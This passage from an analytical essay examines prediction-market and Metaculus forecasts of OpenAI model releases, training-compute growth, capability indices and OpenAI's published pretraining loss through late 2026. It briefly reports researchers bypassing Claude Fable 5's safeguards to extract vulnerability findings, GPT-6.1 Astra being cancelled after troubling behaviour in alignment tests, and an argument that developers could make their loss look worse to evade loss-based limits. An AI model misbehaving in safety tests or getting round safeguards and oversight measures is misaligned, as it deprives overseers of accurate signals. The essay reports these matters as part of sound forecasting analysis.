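The rule based on scale comes closest to answering what someone interested in compute would ask, and it reverses the answers for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 under the name GPT-5, most of these questions would have resolved more than five months earlier, even though the models and their compute would have been the same.

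The arguable cases could also have caused trouble. OpenAI's reasoning models were a big step beyond GPT-4, but Polymarket's rule names OpenAI and credible reporting as sources without otherwise specifying who has to recognise a successor. A trader in the exact-month market asked what would happen if the next model were called "GPT-Orion". The creator responded by adopting an older market's rule about a dropped name. To apply it, somebody would have had to establish that OpenAI would never release a GPT-5, which is hard to do on the day another model comes out. None of these disputes had to be settled, because OpenAI used the expected name.

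### The abandoned attempt

OpenAI's May 2024 statement also prompted a more direct question about scaling. Many people had believed that GPT-5 had been in training since 2023, so if OpenAI had only recently begun, it might have tried once before and given up. Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt* would resolve Yes if a reputable news source indicated that it had.

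One trader doubted the premise because it seemed to come from hype accounts on Twitter. Someone replied that Manifold's prices for an early release implied that training had probably started in 2023. This argument is circular if the traders who set those prices relied on the same hype.

Another objection was that outsiders would probably never hear of an abandoned run. In November 2025, with the deadline weeks away, the price of Yes was 7%. That could mean a 7% chance that OpenAI had abandoned a run if the press was certain to find out, or a 35% chance if the press would find out about only one such run in five. A No resolution would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI had not abandoned a run.

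A Yes would also have been ambiguous. According to the market's description, OpenAI might have restarted because it hit a problem or because the methods behind GPT-4o made a cheaper run possible. A problem would be some evidence for a wall, while a cheaper run would be a sign of better methods.

In July 2025 the creator ruled that a run didn't count as abandoned if it led to a released model, such as GPT-4.5. This is a fair reading of "abandoned", but Epoch thinks OpenAI probably completed a large run meant for GPT-5 and released the result under a lower number, and the ruling excludes that case.

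### GPT-5.5 and the wait for GPT-6

After GPT-5, OpenAI released several models with decimal version numbers, and question writers had to decide which of them counted as new. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?* counted any new model with "GPT-5" in its official name, including specialised variants, and resolved Yes on 6 February. In another Manifold market, on a new model at the level of GPT-5, traders had to ask whether the coding variant GPT-5.3-Codex qualified.

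GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release Sets New Market Expectations* (Miller, 2026) reports that the market probability of a release by that date rose from 87% to 99.6% within a day. Around the same time, according to Orrery, the market probability of a GPT-6 release by 30 September fell 31 points in a day to 50%. GPT-5.5 didn't count as GPT-6 under Polymarket's rules, so the forecast for OpenAI's "next" model could fall even though the company had released a better one.

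Traders seem to have concluded that OpenAI would use the name GPT-6 a little later than they had expected. The contract on a GPT-6 release by the end of 2026 stood at 84% within days of the launch, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?*, and had moved by only 1.5 points in a week. Together, the two prices imply a 68% chance of a release in the last quarter if there was none by the end of September. Only $35 was traded in the December contract in 24 hours, so this estimate is rough.

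On Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*, traders put the chance of a release before June 2026 at 9%. An automated trader called the choice between GPT-6 and another decimal version number a marketing decision. Someone arguing the other way said OpenAI might finish training its next, larger base model by then. Both could have been right, since a company can finish a larger model and still give it a decimal version number.

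Only a handful of people on Metaculus had forecast when the next model would be released. The table shows their autumn 2025 forecasts for *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025).

| When | Forecasters | Median | Range shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 |
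| November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six to nine months before these medians and earlier than the start of every range. If the ranges cover the middle half of the forecast, as they usually do on Metaculus, the crowd had given a release that early less than a 25% chance. The past gaps of 29 and 33 months between whole-numbered GPT versions would have supported an even later forecast. But the median moved by two to three months each time one more person joined the crowd, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general believed.

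It is unclear whether the early date means that scaling sped up. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). That fits Epoch's expectation that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it relies on OpenAI's own statement. How much more compute Astra used depends on how long the run lasted. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 of them would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. That total would be a record, but only about 1/200 of what the old convention required of a GPT-6.

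The results at launch were uneven too, so whether the new whole version number marked a leap depends on the test. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026).

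### A market on the name alone

In the days before the launch, traders were betting on the model's name. Kalshi had one series of contracts on the release of "a model called GPT-6 or greater" and another on the release of Astra under any name. Releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra would satisfy both, but releasing it as GPT-5.7 would satisfy only the second.

On the afternoon of 2 September, Hari found the contract on Astra before October at about 98.5 cents and the one on GPT-6 before October at about 88. Barring a GPT-6 that wasn't Astra,

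P(the name is GPT-6, given a release) ≈ 0.88 / 0.985 ≈ 0.89.

So nearly all of the remaining doubt over "GPT-6 before October" was about whether the model would be called GPT-6. A few hours earlier, at 11 a.m., that contract had traded as low as 17 cents, while the near-term Astra contracts stayed at 93 or better. By 12:30 the GPT-6 contract had jumped to between 83 and 85. Traders were almost certain that the model was about to appear, so it would have been wrong to read the 17% as a sign of stalling progress.

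Hari could find no public statement that explained the reversal. The last report on the name, from July, was that OpenAI hadn't decided. A panel of six AI models, given the contract rules and the public record but no prices, put the chance of the name GPT-6 at 39%. The traders turned out to be right the next day. By then many people inside and outside OpenAI must have known the name, and some may have traded on it, though traders copying one another would have produced the same price movement.

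### Dates that move for other reasons

Astra's release date also depended on safety testing. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest risk level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused some internal work. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in some frontier training after a security incident. In mid-August, traders in Polymarket's *OpenAI's Astra released by…?* (2026) gave a 40% chance of a release by 15 September and 78% by the end of September, but OpenAI released the model sooner than most of them expected.

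OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but cancelled the release in late September. The model was meant to do more complex work with less human help. Safety chief Saachi Jain said it fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* specifies that these included standards for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

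Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* had opened on 4 September with prices of 29% for the end of October and 74% for the end of December. Only one dollar had been traded across the two contracts, so those prices weren't useful forecasts. Any Astra numbered 6.1 or higher would count, so the cancellation made the October contract much less likely to pay, but a successor could still be released by the end of December.

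A missed date like this one is very weak evidence about compute, since OpenAI had already trained the model. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of having a model ready by the deadline if scaling continues and a 40% chance if it hits a wall, and companies always release what they have. A No then lowers the probability of continued scaling from 50% to 25%. If safety tests stop 30% of finished models in either case, a No lowers it only to 38%.

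The evidence can be even weaker if more capable models are more likely to fail tests before release. Suppose tests stop half the finished models if scaling continues but only a tenth if it has hit a wall. The chance of a release by the deadline is then 40% if scaling continues and 36% if it has hit a wall, so neither a release nor the lack of one reveals much about scaling. OpenAI, for example, slowed Astra's release because of what the model could do.

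Governments can also affect when a model is available. US export controls made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. The government imposed them after a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by foreign nationals. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests.

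In Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*, the price rose about 75 points in a day to 99%, one of the largest swings in any question about model availability. The rise reflected a decision in Washington about a model Anthropic had finished weeks before. A question on when Fable 5 would first come out was unaffected, but one on whether the public could use it on 30 June would have resolved No.

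### When only some people get the model

Claude Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was also available only to selected organisations at first. Hall reports that it became available on 4 September to business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, with those on the $20 Plus plan to follow. Whether such a model counts as "released" depends on the question's resolution rule. The table applies four existing rules to each kind of access.

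| Who has access | Some commercial users (Manifold, GPT-6) | General public (Polymarket) | Public, including expensive plans (Kalshi) | Free or at a cost like Plus (Manifold, GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners (Mythos 5, 9 June) | Yes, if they pay for it | No | No | No |
| Selected organisations (Astra, 3 September) | Yes, if they pay for it | No | No | No |
| Plans at $100 and $200 (Astra, 4 September) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
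| The $20 plan (Astra, after that) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On 2 September, a Polymarket contract on Astra's release by 3 September stood at 85.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announces the release that day. But Polymarket's rules don't count private access as a release, and the public had to wait, so on a strict reading the contract should have resolved to No.

Two markets pointed to opposite conclusions about whether Mythos had been released. In Manifold's *June 2026 AI model releases*, which required an official public release, "Claude Mythos (or any variant)" resolved Yes, presumably because the creator counted Fable 5 as a variant. In early September, Kalshi traders gave a 13% to 14% chance that Anthropic would release Mythos before 2027. The two are consistent if the Manifold question is about the underlying model and the Kalshi question is about the version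 without the extra safeguards.

Polymarket's contract on Fable 5's return set conditions on both the model's name and who could use it. Its rules, as Struct reproduces them, describe Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos and accept a model with either name. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 had a qualifying name, but the rules also required public access, which came only with Fable 5 on 1 July.

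If developers increasingly reserve their strongest models for selected users, public release dates will lag further behind the models' capabilities. A question meant to track capability could instead use the date a developer first publishes a result that outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI disclosed on 1 August that an internal version of Astra had produced machine-checkable results on ten open problems in mathematics, more than a month before ordinary subscribers could try the model.

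## What the pooled forecasts implied about continued scaling, and what happened

Release dates are weak evidence of how fast training compute is growing, but one group of Metaculus questions covers this almost directly. Forecasters predict when a developer will release a model trained with 10,000, one million or 100 million times as much compute as GPT-4. In autumn 2025, the medians Metaculus listed next to Barnett's question on GPT-4 were 31 May 2029, June 2032 and March 2034, respectively.

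### Growth rates behind the dates

Two amounts of compute and the time between them give an annual growth factor,

g = (C₂ / C₁)^(1/t),

where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts and t is the number of years. The largest known run in autumn 2025 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July of that year. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 puts the first threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 420 times as much.

| Period | Increase | Years | Growth per year |
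|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 to 31 May 2029 | 420-fold | 3.89 | 4.7-fold |
| 31 May 2029 to June 2032 | 100-fold | 3.04 | 4.5-fold |
| June 2032 to March 2034 | 100-fold | 1.75 | 14-fold |

The first rate is almost the same as the trend at the time, which Epoch AI puts at about fivefold growth per year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. So the crowd expected the largest runs to keep growing at nearly that rate for almost four more years. The questions don't cover model quality, though developers probably wouldn't pay for a run 420 times as large unless they expected better models.

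Developers can't keep increasing the compute of the largest training run 4.7-fold per year just by buying chips at the current pace. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At these rates, the largest run nearly doubles relative to new capacity every year, and by May 2029 the ratio would be about 12 times what it was in July 2025. Longer training runs could supply some of the increase, but developers would have to divert the rest from experiments and serving customers.

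The 14-fold rate is much harder to believe. Reaching the last threshold, 2.1 × 10³³ FLOP, would take about 240 billion chips running for 100 days at a sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second each. Some forecasters may expect AI to be designing chips and building factories by then, but the rate could just as well be an accident of where three separate medians fell. If the middle date were June 2031 instead of June 2032, the implied growth would slow from 9.6-fold per year in the second step to 5.3-fold in the third, instead of accelerating.

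An error of a year is quite possible with 21 forecasters. If they were a random sample from a large population and each gave a single date, the population's median would lie between their sixth and sixteenth dates, in order, with a probability of about 97%. That range covers roughly the middle half of the group, which can easily span several years for an event in the 2030s. An error of a year matters less for the first growth rate, because moving the 2029 date by a year in either direction changes the rate to 3.4-fold or 8.1-fold, and both still mean rapid growth.

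Medians for related questions don't necessarily describe one consistent future either. In the same autumn, 51 Metaculus forecasters had a median of about 10¹⁵ parameters for the largest model trained before 2030, and by June 2026 Metaculus showed 1.29 × 10¹⁵. The older question group on maximum compute has a median of 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the end of 2030. With C = 6ND, that is enough to train a model with 10¹⁵ active parameters on 10¹² tokens, or 0.001 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2-70B. The two medians are consistent only if the model uses around 1% of its parameters, or fewer, for each token.

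### Forecasts during the debate about a wall

Forecasters had plenty of reason to consider that gains from scaling might be stalling. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines declared scaling dead in autumn 2024, when AI companies were reportedly no longer getting sufficient returns from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 later used less compute than GPT-4.5. Even Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, was not much better than smaller models. That could mean diminishing returns or, as Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested, that xAI had tried to brute-force a result without the best algorithms.

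None of the forecasts from this period suggests that forecasters expected progress from scaling to stall. AI Digest's survey opened about a month after the November 2024 reports, and its participants expected large gains during 2025 on all five benchmarks discussed earlier. But OpenAI had just announced o3, so the participants had seen a way to raise scores without a larger pre-training run. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in 2025 opened on 27 February of that year, the day GPT-4.5 came out. The final forecast from its 393 participants was 99.9%, which only shows that they had heard the news by the time the question resolved on 8 August.

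In March, shortly after GPT-4.5, the median forecast for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at the end of 2025 was 64.6%, higher than at any later date mentioned above. In June, Manifold traders still gave a 60% chance that GPT-5 would use at least 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The main exception was the Olympiad market, which fell from about 85% in early 2025 to around 40% in July. Its traders had specific reasons, such as poor results on written proofs, but the fall turned out to be a mistake.

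The release of GPT-5 didn't clearly change the forecasts either. Between September and November 2025, the median date for GPT-6 moved two months earlier and then more than two months later. The forecast for Humanity's Last Exam drifted down to 49.5%, but by then forecasters knew most of the year's scores. Forecasters on the orders-of-magnitude questions expected training compute to grow at nearly the old rate, even though OpenAI had just released a flagship model trained with less. These forecasts were often recorded months apart and came from different crowds, so they can't show whether a particular headline moved a forecast by a few points.

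Some specialists expected scaling to slow temporarily, not end. Josh You of Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that using around half the company's chips for three months would be "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. He didn't expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

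This is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus dates. At 4.7-fold growth per year, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2025. If no run reaches that level before January 2027 and the May 2029 median is still right, compute has to grow about ninefold per year between those two dates. The forecasters probably extended Epoch's trend line without considering where the chips would come from, though they may have expected a pause followed by a very fast recovery.

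In April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Manifold traders' median forecast for the year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 174. The best score on Epoch AI's list in early March was 158.6, for GPT-5.4 Pro. The traders were therefore expecting a gain of about 15 points in ten months, somewhat faster than the earlier 14 points a year. The forecast shows no sign that they expected progress to stall, and they may already have taken Mythos into account.

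### Forecasts and results side by side

The table includes forecasts from every type of question. A single yes/no result can't prove a probability wrong, so the last column shows only which side the forecast fell on.

| Date of forecast | Question | Pooled forecast | Result | Compared with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Run above 6 × 10²³ FLOP by year-end | 70% | No | High |
| From 2021 | Largest run, first Metaculus date | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Slightly high |
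| 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Low |
| 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters | 2.3% | Yes | Low |
| 2022 | Cost of largest run by end of 2024, superforecasters | $35 million | At least $178 million | Low |
| By October 2023 | GPT-4's compute, Tamay's question | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low |
| May 2024 | GPT-5 released in 2024 | 68% | No | Too early |
| Around the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | High |
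| Around the start of 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Around the start of 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Low |
| April 2025 | GPT-5 released April to July | 69% | August | Too early |
| June 2025 | GPT-5's compute at least 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60% | Probably less | Probably high |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold, just before the result | About 40% | Yes | Low |
| September 2025 | GPT-6 release date | 6 May 2027 | 3 September 2026 | Too late |
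| Autumn 2025 | FrontierMath above 85% before 2026 | 14% | No | Favoured the right answer |
| April 2026 | Highest capabilities index score of 2026 | About 174 | 174 by November | Close so far |
| October 2026 | Google first on Arena at month-end | 70% | Google first in mid-November | Probably favoured the right answer |

Averaging these rows into a score for the crowd would be misleading, because the forecasts looked ahead by anything from a few days to several years. The platforms also voided some of the most interesting questions, such as whether the US government would deem a model to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

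The record doesn't really support the idea that forecasters overestimate how much compute a named model uses while underestimating its scores. That pattern would mean they consistently give compute too much credit and better methods too little. Both crowds that forecast GPT-4's compute were too low, by factors of 1.6 and 5.4. The market on GPT-5 was probably too high, and so was the one on the first ASL-3 model, if Nesov's revised guess is right. Both of these apparent overestimates depend on compute estimates that nobody has confirmed.

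The timing doesn't fit either. Forecasters underestimated scores most in 2021 and 2022, when they also underestimated GPT-4's compute and the cost of training. By 2025 their forecasts of named models' compute were probably too high, but their errors on scores went both ways. They may still have underestimated the effect of better methods in 2025, since they got roughly the right scores while assuming more compute than the models had used, an error that can't be seen from the benchmark forecasts alone.

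### Faster progress, smaller known runs

By late 2026, the evidence on compute had diverged from the evidence on capability. In September, Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, 14 months after its release. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold per year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. GPT-6 Astra may have come closer to that figure, since OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest so far, but the company did not publish its total compute.

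Capability grew at least as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index in August 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Scores rose by about 15 points a year between the first two models and 23 between the last two. Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable's score is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but that it is only one data point. The new scoring method accounts for perhaps a point of the difference.

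Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration in the index, of about 90%, to April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and links it to reasoning models. Capabilities were therefore already improving faster when the reports of a wall appeared in November 2024. Those reports were a poor reason to expect slower progress on benchmarks in general, although a lower forecast for SWE-bench Verified would have been closer to the 2025 result.

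People disagree about the cause of the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company's progress on its own version of the index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI assistance with research had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence.

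*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of comments that is still updated, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the acceleration is a one-time gain that competitors have already had, and forecasters shouldn't predict further doublings from it.

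### OpenAI's record of its loss

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which neither benchmarks nor compute totals measure. Models are trained to lower their loss, so the effect of a larger run appears there first. The loss is also an average over many predictions, so it can improve slightly when a model gets slightly better at all of them, whereas a benchmark answer earns no credit until it is right.

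OpenAI published a record of this quantity for its base models, meaning models before post-training, on 22 November 2026. The models were tested on code from the company's codebase that they had not trained on. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this quantity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The measure is called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. If a model gives 50%, 25% and 80% to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity on them is

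(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

According to overfeed.news's *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 0.761. The geometric mean of the probabilities the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten.

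Under a scaling law with steady growth in compute, the loss should fall by less each year. If it suddenly starts falling faster, something has changed, which could be the growth rate of compute, the methods, the data or the measurement.

The curve alone reveals little about how much more compute a lower score requires, because the answer depends on b and E in the formula L = E + a·C^(−b). thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the following estimates assume that GPT-5.2 scored 0.90. With b = 0.05 and a floor E of zero, going from 0.90 to 0.761 takes 29 times as much compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods. With b = 0.1 and the same floor, it takes only about five times as much, which ordinary growth in compute could nearly supply in eleven months.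 With b = 0.05 and a floor of 0.5, it takes about 5,000 times as much. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would make most of this guesswork unnecessary.

The slow years before 2026 suggest that the reports of November 2024 were largely right that pre-training at OpenAI was stuck or nearly so. They were wrong only if readers took them to mean that AI progress was ending. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, much of the 2026 drop was catching up. The average decline from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.04 per year, and the recent rate is four times that, not seven.

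However, one company catching up can't be the whole explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens are 5% longer on average, a model that predicts the same text equally well has a 5% higher loss per token, so 0.91 becomes 0.96. Real progress between the two models could then look like a plateau. This wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected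 that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. thezvi thinks this is possible but doubts it.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of what makes models useful. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
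|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed, because the gains came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four but was weaker than o1 and o3. In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell sharply with no matching break in the capability indices. According to Techkoll, METR researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens to work through a problem, and that progress on this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays nearly flat.

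### A forecasting question about loss

Until November 2026 a platform would have struggled to settle any question about the loss of leading models, because their developers rarely published it. With the new record, a platform could ask, for example, whether OpenAI will report a released model with a log-perplexity below 0.70 on the same test data by the end of 2027. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, or almost three years at the rate before 2026. The deadline falls well between the two, so the answer would be good evidence of whether the faster decline had lasted.

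The question would depend on OpenAI continuing to publish, and on nobody having a reason to distort the number. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a developer under such a limit could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost almost nothing. Developers usually have reasons to exaggerate their benchmark scores, but a limit based on loss would give them a reason to understate their progress, which alone could make the question resolve No.

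### Objections to pooled forecasts

Critics can point out that many of the crowds are tiny. More forecasters would help less than one might think, though, because so many of them rely on the same public trend. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For 21 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.9. For a thousand forecasters it comes to 2.0. The formula is for averages rather than medians, but the problem is the same. When the orders-of-magnitude crowd arrives at 4.7-fold growth and Epoch's trend is fivefold, the match is hardly independent confirmation.

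Extending a current trend is often the best forecast available. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat an algorithm that did this. Hadshar found that some of the tournament's forecasts on training costs and hardware prices were already inaccurate by 2023, within a year of the final updates. A forecaster who had ignored the arguments for a pause and extended the long-run growth in spending would have done better. But the forecasters of 2019 were wrong when they extended a trend that had just ended, and so were the traders who applied the growth of record training runs to GPT-5.

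A market's use of play money is a weaker reason to doubt its forecasts than it sounds. Traders on Manifold, which uses play money, did badly on GPT-5's release date but have been close so far on the capabilities index. On Polymarket, which uses real money, contracts on placeholder companies still sat at 50 cents. These cases don't directly compare play money with real money, since the questions were different, but they suggest checking whether anyone is trading before considering which currency they use.

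The long wait for payment is a more serious problem for real-money markets. At 5% interest, a dollar due in March 2034 was worth about 66 cents in autumn 2025, so in a market that paid no interest, even an event sure to happen could trade at 66%. Metaculus avoids this problem because its forecasters don't stake anything. But they get no score until the question resolves, so they have little reason to return every few months to update a forecast for 2034.

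The best evidence in favour of the crowds comes from questions that looked about a year ahead. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey had about a third of the error of a forecast of no change, and Metaculus did better than Hypermind and Steinhardt on the benchmarks for June 2023. No comparable record exists for forecasts five or ten years ahead, because too few have resolved.

Sarma and colleagues are more optimistic about forecasting compute than about forecasting most other aspects of AI. They think compute trends are useful for prediction because they follow from hardware economics and investors' informed bets. This argument works well for total computing capacity, since companies order chips and start construction years in advance. It works less well for the largest training run, because a developer can decide within months to use the same chips for something else. By You's estimate,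 OpenAI had enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, but it released a smaller GPT-5 instead.
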